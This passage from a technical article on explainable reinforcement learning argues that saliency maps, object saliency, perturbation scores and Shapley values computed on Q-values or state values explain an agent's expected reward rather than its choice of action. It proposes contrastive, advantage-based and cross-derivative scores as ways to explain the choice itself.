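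### Identical behaviour with different saliency maps

The potential can be any bounded function of the state that meets these conditions, so a designer can change what the state value depends on without changing the optimal behaviour. For example, the corridor could contain a lamp that has no effect on the agent or the goal. A designer could then compare three versions of the reward, with the agent starting ten steps from the goal and the lamp off.

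| Potential outside the goal | Q(towards goal) | Q(away) | Effect on V of moving to 50 steps away | Effect on V of switching the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.895 | −0.302 | 0 |
| Φ = V* | 0 | −0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ = −100 if the lamp is on, 0 if off | 0.914 | 0.895 | −0.302 | +100 |

The action gap is 0.018 in every row, and an agent with these Q-values walks to the goal in each case. But a saliency map of the state value would highlight distance under the original reward, nothing when Φ = V*, and mostly the lamp under the third potential. Replacing 100 with a million would make the lamp 10,000 times as salient without changing the agent's actions.

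If the lamp stays on, the shaped reward includes an extra 1 for each step and an extra 100 for reaching the goal. An agent that takes longer collects more of the small rewards but waits longer for the large one. These effects cancel, so the discounted total of the extra reward is 100 whatever the agent does. The agent would be right to expect this extra reward, but it adds the same amount to the value of every action and so gives no reason to walk in one direction rather than another.

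When Φ = V*, the state value is zero everywhere, so the blank map is also a correct account of it. Every correct step has a shaped reward of zero, and every wrong step brings an immediate penalty. The Q-values are then the advantages of the optimal policy, so a change in the state would alter the Q-value of the action taken only if the change made some other action better.

The three agents received different rewards, so it is reasonable for their maps to differ if the maps are meant to explain what each agent expects. But maps meant to explain why the agents took the same steps have no difference in behaviour to account for. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to gauge transformations in physics, which change the mathematical description of a system but nothing observable. In the corridor, the steps are observable, while the state value depends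 partly on the designer's choice of potential.

The result applies to exact values, and agents that are still learning can behave differently. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the choice of potential affects how quickly an agent learns, but not the optimal policy. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, remarks that setting Φ = V* would make learning easy, since the optimal state value would then be zero everywhere. The lamp would probably make learning harder, because with it on, a network would have to estimate values near 101 accurately enough to detect a difference of 0.018 between two actions. Two agents trained for a limited time on these rewards might well end up with different policies.

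### Reading weights from a value function

*VRAIL* (Vectorized Reward-based Attribution for Interpretable Learning; Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses potential shaping both to train an agent and to explain it. The method alternates between training a DQN on the task and training a simpler model to predict the DQN's state values from features of the state. The prediction becomes the potential for the next round of DQN training, and the simpler model's weights serve as the explanation.

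Kim and colleagues tested VRAIL on a version of the taxi task, with 19 features for the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. One version of the model gives each feature a single weight, and the other gives a weight to each pair of features. The DQN alone converged by their standard in 8 of 10 runs, the single-weight version in all 10 and the pairwise version in 9. To reach a reward of 5, the DQN alone needed about 718 epochs on average, the single-weight version 736 and the pairwise version 660. Such effects on learning are compatible with the theorem, but a difference of one or two runs in ten is weak evidence that the shaping helped.

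Some of the interpretive claims concern value. In the single-weight model, the feature for whether the passenger is in the taxi has the largest weight. We can reasonably conclude that the agent expects more reward once the passenger is aboard, since the remaining journey is shorter. Kim and colleagues also call having the passenger aboard a key subgoal, which fits the weight if "subgoal" means a state from which the agent expects high reward.

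Other claims concern behaviour, and the weights can't establish them:

- Kim and colleagues take higher weights at accessible positions to indicate more frequent movement there. But the state value measures the reward that the agent expects from a position, and it can be high in a place the taxi rarely visits.
- They read the stronger weights for the passenger's location than for the destination as a sign that the agent gives priority to the pick-up. Any taxi that completes the task has to collect the passenger first, so the order of events would be the same whatever the weights were.
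- They conclude that having the passenger aboard plays a central role in shaping the policy. This is probably true, because the taxi has to go to the passenger before the pick-up and to the destination afterwards. But a feature that raised every Q-value equally could have received the same weight.

The potential also changes the values that the next round of training produces. Kim and colleagues fit the model again to the agent's updated value function, but don't say whether they first add the potential back. If they don't add it back, a perfect fit in one round would make the optimal state values zero in the next, and the model could then fit them with every weight at zero. The passenger feature would go from having the largest weight to having a weight of zero, even though the taxi's best route stayed the same.

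## Explanation methods that measure values

VRAIL is one of several methods that compute an explanation from an agent's values. A simple test shows whether such an explanation can account for a choice. If changing a feature adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, the choice stays the same, so a score that explains the choice should give that feature zero.

One reason for scoring values anyway is that they determine the action. Wang and colleagues justify one of their two measures of importance this way, arguing that the Q-value "critically impacts which actions to choose", so a feature's effect on the Q-value can explain the action. A DQN does choose actions by their Q-values, but only the differences between those values affect the choice.

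### The value of the chosen action

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described two kinds of saliency map for agents that play Atari games. Their pixel map is the gradient of the Q-value of the action taken, â:

w = ∂Q(s,â)/∂s

Li and colleagues used it to look for the pixels behind an agent's decision.

Writing the Q-value as b(s) + c(s,a), as before, shows what the gradient contains. For any input x,

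∂Q(s,â)/∂x = ∂b(s)/∂x + ∂c(s,â)/∂x

and the term in b is the same for every action. In the one-step task of Wang and colleagues, the derivative at the best action is 100 for the feature that never affects the choice and 1 for the feature that determines it.

An image classifier has the same weakness in principle, because adding a constant to every class score doesn't change the label. But the usual training loss depends on the scores only through a softmax, where the constant cancels, so learning one doesn't reduce the loss. A DQN learns to predict reward, so it has to accurately learn the part of the value that all actions share. When action gaps are small, that part accounts for most of the variation in its outputs. A technique that works acceptably on classifiers can therefore fail on a DQN.

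Li and colleagues found pixel maps hard to read. In a Ms. Pac-Man example the agent moves right, and the pixel map highlights only a vague region of the maze. They therefore proposed *object saliency*, which scores whole objects. The method finds the objects by comparing the screen with template images, paints over one of them in the background colour to make a new state s′, and computes

w = Q(s,â) − Q(s′,â)

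A positive score marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. These labels make sense for an effect on value, but Li and colleagues present the maps as explanations of why the agent took an action. Wang and colleagues similarly describe saliency maps by Iyer and colleagues (2018) as attempts to explain an agent's decisions.

A shared shift of d changes this score by exactly d. Suppose that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man lowers the agent's prospects equally, whichever way it turns:

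| Action | Q-value with the ghost | Q-value with the ghost painted over | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (taken) | 22 | 30 | −8 |
| Left | 19 | 27 | −8 |
| Up | 15 | 23 | −8 |

The map for moving right would mark the ghost as important, but the maps for the two rejected moves would be identical to it. If the ghost lowers the value of all three moves equally, it can't be the reason the agent goes right.

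Now suppose the ghost blocks the passage on the left, lowering the value of moving left from 27 to 10 and leaving the value of moving right at 22. Without the ghost the agent would go left, so the ghost is the whole reason it moves right. Yet the ghost's score for that move is 22 − 22 = 0. Object saliency measures only the change in the value of the action taken, so it gives a score of zero to any object that affects the decision only by lowering the values of the other actions.

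Calculating the scores for the other actions would take almost no extra computation, since a DQN outputs all its Q-values in one pass. Li and colleagues say their map takes two passes for each object, whatever the number of actions.

They also say that the method can work with any deep reinforcement-learning model, and they trained A3C agents as well as DQNs. An A3C network has no Q-values to subtract, so anyone applying the method to it must choose another output. That choice determines whether the map describes the policy or the agent's expectations.

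### Separate maps for the actor and the critic

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, avoided that ambiguity by drawing two maps. They studied A3C agents, and for each frame they blurred a small patch of the screen and ran the network again. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen. They repeated this for patches spaced five pixels apart and calculated two scores for each patch:

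S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

S_π = ½ Σ_a (u_a − u′_a)²

V is the critic's estimate of the state value. The u_a are the actor's *logits*, which a softmax converts into action probabilities. A prime marks the output after blurring.

Greydanus and colleagues intended the critic's map to show the information used to estimate value and the actor's map to show the information used to select an action. The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. As an agent learned Breakout, the critic's map came to highlight the upper left of the brick wall, where a tunnel would bring many points, and the actor's map the ball and the paddle.

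A shared shift of d adds ½d² to the critic's score, which is correct for a map of the value estimate. A change confined to the critic's output doesn't affect the actor's map. The formulas and labels therefore keep value and choice mostly separate. Mistakes are more likely when someone interprets the maps or applies a formula to another kind of agent.

A critic's map can easily be mistaken for evidence of how the agent chooses its actions, as in one of the paper's interpretations of Breakout. The critic was fairly inactive in one frame, began to highlight the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and continued for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode". But a critic would also respond to that part of the wall if the agent merely expected more points once the tunnel opened. To show that the agent had begun to aim differently,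 they would need evidence from the actor's map or the agent's play.

A similar question arises for a frame from Pong in which the agent has just played a shot its opponent can't return. The saliency centres on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that neither paddle can now alter the outcome. If so, all the actions are worth about the same, and the ball matters to the agent's prospects but hardly to its choice of action. Whether the saliency reflects the agent's expectations or its policy depends on which of the two maps highlights the ball.

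The actor's map has a smaller flaw, which is that adding the same number to every logit raises the score without changing any of the probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but some of the extra detail may come from these shared shifts and have no bearing on the agent's choice. A3C's training constrains the logits only through the probabilities, so the network can vary the shared part of the logits from one frame to the next.

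The problem becomes serious when someone applies the actor's formula to a DQN. A DQN has no policy logits, and its list of Q-values looks like a natural replacement. With four actions, a shift of 3 in every Q-value scores ½ × 4 × 3² = 18, although nothing about the choice has changed. A different patch can earn the same score by reversing the decision:

| Screen | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Q₄ | Best action | Score |
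|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 4 | – |
| Patch A blurred | 13 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 18 |
| Patch B blurred | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

We can split the score to see what it mixes. Let Δ_a be the change in the Q-value of action a, n the number of actions and m the mean of the changes. Then

½ Σ_a Δ_a² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ_a (Δ_a − m)²

The term in m² comes from the average change, and the remaining sum is zero exactly when every contrast stays the same. The split is 18 + 0 for patch A and 4.5 + 13.5 for patch B, so the total alone, 18 for both, doesn't distinguish them.

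Squaring also exaggerates any imbalance between the two parts. In the corridor from the previous section, a score based on the change in one Q-value made distance look about 17 times as important as direction. The squared score on both Q-values would make distance look about 270 times as important.

### Two measures from one causal model

Wang and colleagues offer one measure based on the action and another based on the Q-value, so their paper allows a direct comparison on the same agent. Both measures start from a causal model, fitted to records of the agent's behaviour, of how the features affect one another and the action. To score feature i, the method increases it by a small amount δ, lets the features that depend on it adjust, and works out the new state s′ and the action a′ that the agent would take there. It keeps the random influences on the original situation fixed. The two scores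 are

action-based importance = |a′ − a| / δ

Q-value-based importance = |Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)| / δ

In practice, Wang and colleagues average the results of increasing and decreasing the feature.

If the change shifts all the Q-values by the same amount d, an agent that takes the highest-valued action still makes the same choice. The action-based importance is therefore 0 if the fitted model reproduces the agent's policy. The Q-value-based importance is |d|/δ.

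Wang and colleagues added the Q-value-based measure because the action-based one often gives zero when there are only a few actions. Suppose a Blackjack player draws a card on any total below 18. Changing a total of 15 by one point in either direction doesn't alter the action, so the total gets a score of zero. A feature with no causal path to the action, such as the colour of the table, also gets zero. An action-based score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the player ignores the feature or the change was too small to reach a threshold.

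The Q-value-based score responds in the first case, but it is also ambiguous. A positive score can come from a feature that would alter the action if it changed by more, or from one, like the pests, that affects only the harvest. Wang and colleagues gave the pest example to warn of this. They recommend the action-based measure by default, with the Q-value-based one as a supplement.

Their Blackjack experiment nevertheless favours the supplement. The agent observed the total of its hand, whether it held an ace that could count as 11, and the dealer's visible card, and chose between drawing and sticking. When the hand's total was changed by one point, its action-based importance was zero at most steps. Its Q-value-based importance was positive more often, and Wang and colleagues judged this more reasonable because the hand is intuitively crucial to the decision.

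The hand is crucial in Blackjack, but the Q-value-based score is weak evidence of this. Raising a total from 19 to 20 improves the player's chance of winning, even though sticking is right in both cases. The hand would therefore score well at that step even if it didn't affect the choice. All three features also affect when a player should draw, so Blackjack can't be used to test whether a measure wrongly credits a feature that affects only the value.

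A more direct way to avoid the zeros is to change the hand by more than one point, which the definition of decision dependence allows. For the player who draws below 18, replacing 15 with 19 changes the action. Wang and colleagues instead advise making δ as small as is computationally feasible. A small δ suits a continuous action, such as the amount of irrigation, but makes zeros more likely when there are only two actions.

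The name given to a measure can also mislead. Wang and colleagues extended the Blackjack analysis to earlier steps to measure how past states and actions affect the action at step 4. They found that the importance of the hand stayed flat over time and that more recent actions mattered more. They describe the result as importance for the action, but they calculated it from Q-values, so it measures how much past events would have changed the agent's expected reward at step 4. That expected reward could change even if the agent's decision about drawing a card stayed the same.

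### Shapley values of a value function

Shapley values have the same problem as a single perturbation, even though they use changes to many combinations of features. They divide up whatever output they are applied to, including any part that all the actions share.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* examines what happens when that output is a Q-value. The calculation needs a *characteristic function*, which gives the output when only a subset C of the features is known. For a Q-value, the paper averages over the states that match the known features:

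v(C) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) Q(s′,a)

Here s_C stands for the known feature values and p(s′ | s_C) for how often the agent is in state s′ when it observes them. The formula averages values computed for an agent that sees every feature. If the agent could not see a feature, it might act differently and earn a different reward, but the formula does not account for that change. Shapley values of a value function therefore explain only its predictions.

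Its simplest example is a small grid world in which going north is best in all four non-terminal states. Going north is worth 8 in states 1 and 2 and 9 in states 3 and 4. In state 1, both coordinates, x and y, equal 1. If neither is known, the average value of going north is 8.5. Learning y rules out states 3 and 4 and lowers the average to 8, whether or not x is already known. Learning x never changes the average. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5 and that of x is 0. But the agent would go north and collect 8 with or without either coordinate, so y affects the value without influencing the choice.

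Noughts and crosses shows the opposite error. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every state is worth zero, and every Shapley value of the state value is also zero. This holds even when the agent must block a line to avoid losing. The opponent's two marks in that line determine where the agent must play, but the explanation assigns them no importance.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

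*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* turns the argument into three separate explanations, under the name SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). Each has its own characteristic function for a state s and a set of known features C:

- *Behaviour*: the average probability of action a over the states that match the known features, E[π(S,a) | S_C = s_C].
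- *Outcome*: the expected return when the agent starts in s, acts on the known features alone whenever it is in s, and follows its full policy everywhere else.
- *Prediction*: the average estimated value over the states that match the known features, E[v̂(S) | S_C = s_C].

The averages are over the states the agent visits under its own policy. Outcomes and predictions both concern reward, so they are easy to confuse. The outcome calculation uses the real state and measures how much reward the agent would lose by knowing less. The prediction calculation measures how an estimate of the reward would change if the person making the estimate knew less but the agent still saw everything.

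The paper illustrates the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the next, it points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination by an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The Shapley values for the car's actual choices are:

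| What SVERL explains | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return, so the outcome values are zero. The prediction values are negative because the car has further to go than average. At the second junction, without knowing the sign, the car would have an even chance of leaving the map, which would reduce its expected return from 9 to 4. The two features share the credit for preventing that loss.

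The sign of a feature's score can also differ between explanations. In the paper's version of Mastermind, an agent must guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It first guesses AA and is told that one letter is correct. This reply has positive behaviour and outcome scores because it narrows the possible codes to two, but a negative prediction score because a reply of zero would have identified the code at once. A reader who mistook the prediction score for an explanation of the decision would conclude that the most useful clue on the board had counted against the guess.

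The road-sign example also shows a limitation of the behaviour explanation. The car follows only the arrow, yet the distance gets half the credit. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always appears with an arrow to the right, so either feature is enough to predict the turn. SVERL's average uses this correlation, so a feature can get credit for the information it carries even if the policy doesn't use it. Under the definition used here, which holds other features fixed, the car's decision doesn't depend on the distance.

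Alternatively, we can fill in the hidden features from their overall distribution, independently of the known ones, so that a feature the policy never uses always gets zero. But this produces impossible combinations, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles, where the policy may be undefined. The framework mostly uses the version that respects correlations for this reason. Its other justification is that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a guaranteed zero for unused features matters little in practice. That is reasonable for networks, but readers still can't tell a feature the policy uses from one that is merely correlated with it.

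The earlier Shapley example on the farm avoids this complication, because soil and pests vary independently there. For an agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value, in a field with dry soil and no pests, the three explanations are:

| What SVERL explains | Dry soil | No pests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of watering) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome (return) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Prediction (state value) | −1 | 2.25 |

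If both features were hidden, the agent would water half the time and expect (16 + 13.5)/2 = 14.75 in this field. If it knew the soil feature, it would water and expect 16. The outcome explanation attributes the whole gain of 1.25 to the soil. The average state value over the four possible fields is also 14.75, so the prediction explanation divides the same 1.25, but it attributes 2.25 to the absence of pests and −1 to the dry soil.

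Pests get no credit for the outcome because that calculation takes every expected return from the actual state of the field. Any effect they have on the harvest is present whether or not the agent knows about them, so it cancels when we subtract one expected return from another. Potential shaping is a more general example. It changes the return from state s by −Φ(s) under every policy, including policies that act on partial knowledge, so it leaves all the outcome scores unchanged, but it can change the prediction scores by any amount, depending on the designer's choice of Φ.

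An outcome explanation still doesn't explain the choice. It assigned zero to both features of the first road sign because the two turns were equally good, even though the arrow determined which turn the car took.

### Subtracting one action's scores from another's

Shapley values are *linear*, meaning that if we combine two outputs u and v with weights α and β, each feature's scores for u and v combine with the same weights. This makes it possible to remove the shared part from a value-based explanation.

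φ_i(αu + βv) = α φ_i(u) + β φ_i(v)

Setting α = 1 and β = −1, and using the Q-values of two actions as the outputs, gives

φ_i(Q(·,a)) − φ_i(Q(·,a′)) = φ_i(Q(·,a) − Q(·,a′))

The expression on the right is the Shapley value of the contrast, which doesn't contain b(s) in any state. The shared part therefore also cancels from the average for every set of known features, provided both calculations treat the hidden features the same way.

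On the farm, with dry soil and no pests, the scores are:

| Output | Average with both features hidden | Dry soil | No pests | Value with both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(water) | 13.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 16 |
| Q(wait) | 13.5 | −2.25 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| Q(water) − Q(wait) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.5 |

The explanation of either action alone makes the absence of pests look important. Subtracting one explanation from the other removes that feature and gives a score to the soil, which had none in the explanation of watering.

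Correlations between features still affect the scores despite the cancellation. Suppose half of all fields are dry and free of pests, and the other half are moist and infested. Knowing whether a field has pests then also reveals whether its soil is moist. With SVERL's averages, the two features would split the 2.25 equally, so pests would get 1.125 even though they don't affect the contrast. Filling in the hidden feature independently of the known one would return the pests' score to zero.

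Subtracting also changes the question from why the agent waters with a given probability to why it values watering more than waiting. An agent with many actions has many such comparisons, and a feature may matter to only some of them.

### Faster calculation

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because each one requires the output for every subset of features, averaged over the states. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes a four-by-four game of Minesweeper as at the limit of feasible exact calculation. The game has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a direct calculation could involve up to 2¹⁶ × 175,000, or about 11 billion, terms for each explanation.

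Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the calculation with learned models, in a method called FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, it trains two of them:

1. One model estimates the characteristic function. It receives states in which a special value replaces a random subset of the features, and it tries to predict the policy's original probability for an action. Several states can look the same once some features are hidden, so the model does best by predicting their average, which is exactly the quantity that the characteristic function requires.
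2. Another model takes a complete state and an action and outputs a Shapley value for every feature. Training adjusts these values until, for a random subset C, their sum matches the change in probability from knowing nothing to knowing C. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features, so that the scores add up to the right total.

Explaining outcomes takes more work because the return depends on everything that happens later. Beechey and Şimşek train one value function that also takes the state to be explained and the subset of known features as inputs, which avoids solving a separate learning problem for each pair of state and subset. They prove that the method recovers the exact behaviour scores in every state the agent visits if the models are flexible enough and training is perfect.

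Computing an explanation faster doesn't change how it responds to a shift shared by all actions. The behaviour and prediction models have the same design, but the behaviour model is trained to predict the action probability and the prediction model to predict the estimated value. Using the value as the target gives a quick approximation to an explanation of value, including the part that all actions share.

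Approximation makes subtraction riskier. When the shared part is large, small percentage errors in the actions' scores can exceed the true difference between those scores. Ten steps from the goal in the corridor, errors of 1% in opposite directions would be as large as the gap between the two Q-values. Training the models on the difference between the actions' scores would be safer, because the shared part would cancel before learning begins.

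### How later papers describe the methods

According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, several earlier applications ran SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, on a value function. The results explain the function's predictions under the assumption that features are independent, and the paper warns against reading them as explanations of behaviour. Other applications ran SHAP on the policy, which is the right output for explaining a choice.

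Later work does not always make this distinction. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) cites both SVERL papers as applying SHAP to the outputs of value functions. The SVERL papers criticise that practice, and the description omits their explanations of behaviour and outcomes. The mistake is only in the description of earlier work, because *ReShap* defines its own scores on the policy.

Their formula for a policy that outputs a single action has a different problem. It averages the actions over the states that match the known features. This makes sense if the actions are quantities, and it is tolerable for their example of two actions coded as −1 and 1, where the average shows which action the policy takes more often. But their Ms. Pac-Man agent has nine separate moves. If it would take move 2 in half of the matching states and move 8 in the other half, the average is move 5, which it would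 not take in any of them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* had already called this formula invalid for discrete actions. Their other formula avoids the problem by averaging probabilities.

Surveys can obscure the distinction between value dependence and decision dependence by having no category for it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the categories of three surveys published between 2022 and 2025 into one list of what explanations in reinforcement learning are meant to explain. The five entries are an action (105 papers), a trajectory (11), a whole policy (192), the agent's objective (3) and the learning process (17). None of them is the agent's estimate of its future reward, so a saliency map of the state value would have to go under a heading that doesn't fit, most likely "action" if the map is of a single state. Rachum and colleagues also note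 that some papers don't state explicitly what they are explaining.

These cases show that a method's name or category is an unreliable guide to what it measures. The method's formula and the output it uses determine that. The cases do not show how often researchers make the mistake. The table below applies the shared-shift test to each method, assuming a feature that varies independently of the other features and only adds d to every Q-value in the state.

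| Method | Output it scores | Does a shared shift change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel map (Li and colleagues) | Gradient of the chosen action's Q-value | Yes, by the gradient of the shared part |
| Object saliency (Li and colleagues) | Change in the chosen action's Q-value | Yes, by d |
| Critic's map (Greydanus and colleagues) | Squared change in the state value | Yes, ½d² |
| Actor's map (Greydanus and colleagues) | Squared change in the logits | No, unless the logits also shift together |
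| Actor's formula applied to a DQN with n actions | Squared change in all the Q-values | Yes, ½nd² |
| Action-based importance (Wang and colleagues) | Change in the action | No |
| Q-value-based importance (Wang and colleagues) | Change in the Q-value after the agent chooses again | Yes, \|d\|/δ |
| Shapley values of a Q-value or state value | Predicted return | Yes |
| SVERL, behaviour | Probability of an action | No |
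| SVERL, outcome | Return when the agent knows less | No |
| Difference between two actions' Shapley values | Contrast between Q-values | No |

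## Explanation methods that compare actions

Subtracting one action's Shapley values from another's removes whatever the two actions share. The same repair works for gradient maps and perturbations.

### Scoring a contrast

To explain why an agent prefers its chosen action â to a rival a′, a gradient map can differentiate the contrast instead of a single Q-value:

∂[Q(s,â) − Q(s,a′)]/∂x = ∂c(s,â)/∂x − ∂c(s,a′)/∂x

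For a perturbation that turns state s into s′, the score becomes

w = [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a′)] − [Q(s′,â) − Q(s′,a′)]

The shared part b(s) drops out of both formulas, so a shared shift of any size scores zero.

This corrects both errors that object saliency made in the Ms. Pac-Man examples. When moving right is compared with moving left, the ghost that lowered the values of all three moves equally now scores (22 − 19) − (30 − 27) = 0, and the ghost that blocked the left passage scores (22 − 10) − (22 − 27) = 17.

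The drawback is that we have to specify the alternative action. Suppose moving up is worth 15 with or without the blocking ghost. The ghost's score for moving right instead of up is then (22 − 15) − (22 − 15) = 0. The ghost explains why the agent prefers right to left, but not why it prefers right to up. A contrastive map therefore needs a label that gives both actions.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares the best action with the second best by taking the difference between the outcomes the agent expects after each. This comparison can miss a feature that changes the agent's choice. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 12, 11 and 0, and removing a feature raises only the last, to 20. The contrast between the first two actions stays at 1, so the feature scores zero, yet the agent now takes the third action. The contrast between the first and third actions falls from 12 to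 −8. For an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, we can rule out a change of choice only by comparing the original action with every other action.

Language models raise the same problem with far more rivals, since they choose each word or word fragment (a *token*) by computing a logit for every token in their vocabulary. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an explanation of one logit can give weight to words that raise many candidates' logits alike. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually give the most weight to "from", which favours verbs ending in "-ing" but not one such verb over another. Explaining the difference between two logits picks out "dog" when the rival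 is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". In a user study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words the model had favoured, and were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Contrastive explanations raised their accuracy only slightly over ordinary ones, from 64.0% to 65.6% for one method and from 63.1% to 64.6% for another. A suitable rival can also be hard to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each wrong token with one that would have steered the model back towards a correct answer. The study found clean pairs for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and many of the mathematical errors among them remained unexplained.

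### The advantage as an action's effect

An explainer who doesn't want to pick a single rival can compare the action with an average of what the agent might do, which is what the advantage measures. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret it as the action's causal effect on the return. They start from a definition used in statistics, where the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome of another treatment. With more than two actions, it is unclear which one should play the part of the other treatment. Pan and colleagues resolve this by comparing the action with what would normally happen, meaning what the agent's own policy would do:

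E[return | s, a] − E[return | s] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

They explain that a plain subtraction is enough because the agent fully observes the environments they consider, so no hidden factor can influence both the action and the return.

Their main example is a chain of states. In each state the agent chooses "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for a reward of 0, and it moves to the next state either way. Suppose the chain never ends, the discount is 0.9, and the agent chooses each action half the time. Then "up" is worth 5.5 and "down" is worth 4.5. If the agent learns to choose "up" in every later state, these values rise to 10 and 9, even though the present choice has not changed. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases.

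Pan and colleagues looked for the same stability in a simplified version of Breakout. They estimated Q-values and advantages for 3,072 state-action pairs while training a PPO agent, and found that the advantages changed less from one policy update to the next. They expect the same result in tasks where different routes pass through the same bottleneck, such as a doorway. In a task where each action leads to a separate branch, the advantages would be unstable too.

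Attribution to an advantage passes the shared-shift test as long as the agent's action probabilities also stay the same. On the farm, pests lower Q(water) and V by the same 4.5. For a feature that does affect the choice, however, the size of the score depends on which baseline we subtract:

| Baseline subtracted from Q(water) | Dry soil | Moist soil | Effect of moisture | Effect of pests in dry soil |
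|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(wait) | 2.5 | −2 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Plain average of the two Q-values | 1.25 | −1 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Highest Q-value | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All three baselines give pests a score of zero, but they give moisture different scores. Contrasting the two actions avoids this problem because the baseline cancels out.

Training has the same freedom. The standard formula for improving a policy by gradient ascent weights the change in each action's probability by Q(s,a) − b(s), where b can be any function of the state. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and

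Σ_a b(s)∇π(a|s) = b(s)∇Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s)∇1 = 0

The choice of b therefore affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

Using the state value as the baseline makes the explanation depend on the policy. If the agent waters dry soil with probability 0.8, the advantage of watering is 0.5. If the probability is 0.2, the state value is 14 and the advantage is 2, although watering has the same consequences. Part of a feature's score can therefore come from a change in how often the agent takes the action rather than in what the action achieves.

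If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its state value equals that Q-value. The advantage of the chosen action is therefore zero in every state, and a gradient map of that advantage would be blank. To get an informative map, we would have to explain the advantage of a rejected action, which is that action's Q-value minus the chosen action's.

The causal reading is also limited to the effect of the action on the return. Explaining the choice requires knowing how a feature affects the action. In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction have an advantage of zero, but the arrow determines which one the car takes.

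### When actions form a continuum

An agent that sets a steering angle or an amount of water has infinitely many alternatives to its chosen action, so we can't compare that action with each one. Instead, we can calculate how the best action changes when a feature changes.

Write a*(s) for the action with the highest Q-value, and use subscripts for derivatives, so that Q_a is the slope of Q as the action changes. If the best action lies inside the allowed range and not at one of its ends, the slope there is zero:

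Q_a(s, a*(s)) = 0

When the state changes, the best action has to move in such a way that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to s gives

Q_as + Q_aa · da*/ds = 0

and therefore

da*/ds = −(Q_aa)⁻¹ Q_as

We assume that Q_aa, the curvature of Q at the peak, is negative. The *cross-derivative* Q_as measures how a feature changes the benefit of doing slightly more of the action. Any term b(s) vanishes from the first line because its slope with respect to the action is zero. The result doesn't contain Q_s, the derivative that a value-based gradient map displays.

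The cross-derivative is a contrast between neighbouring actions. For a small step h,

∂[Q(s,a+h) − Q(s,a)]/∂s ≈ h · Q_as

In the aiming task, where Q = 100·s2 − (a − s1)², the curvature in a is −2. The cross-derivative is 2 for s1, the direction of the target, and 0 for s2. The formula gives da*/ds1 = 1 and da*/ds2 = 0, so the aim changes by the same amount as the target direction and does not depend on s2. A gradient map of the state value ranked these features the opposite way, with 0 for s1 and 100 for s2.

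Short time steps don't distort the formula either. In Baird's control problem, the only term that contains the action is −Δt·k₃(k₁x + u)², where Δt is the length of the step. The curvature is −2Δt·k₃ and the cross-derivative is −2Δt·k₁k₃. Both shrink with Δt, but Δt cancels in their ratio, so the best velocity changes by −k₁ for each unit of position. The ratio is less reliable for a trained network, because we would be dividing one small estimate by another, and errors in either could be large.

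The formula has other limits:

- It needs a peak inside the range. In the one-step task of Wang and colleagues, with reward 100·S2 + a·S1, the Q-value is a straight line in a, so the curvature is zero and the best action jumps from one end of the range to the other.
- It needs a smooth network. Many networks use rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear in the action, so the curvature is zero almost everywhere. If the agent has a separate actor, we can avoid the problem by differentiating the actor's output.
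- It describes small changes only, like any gradient.

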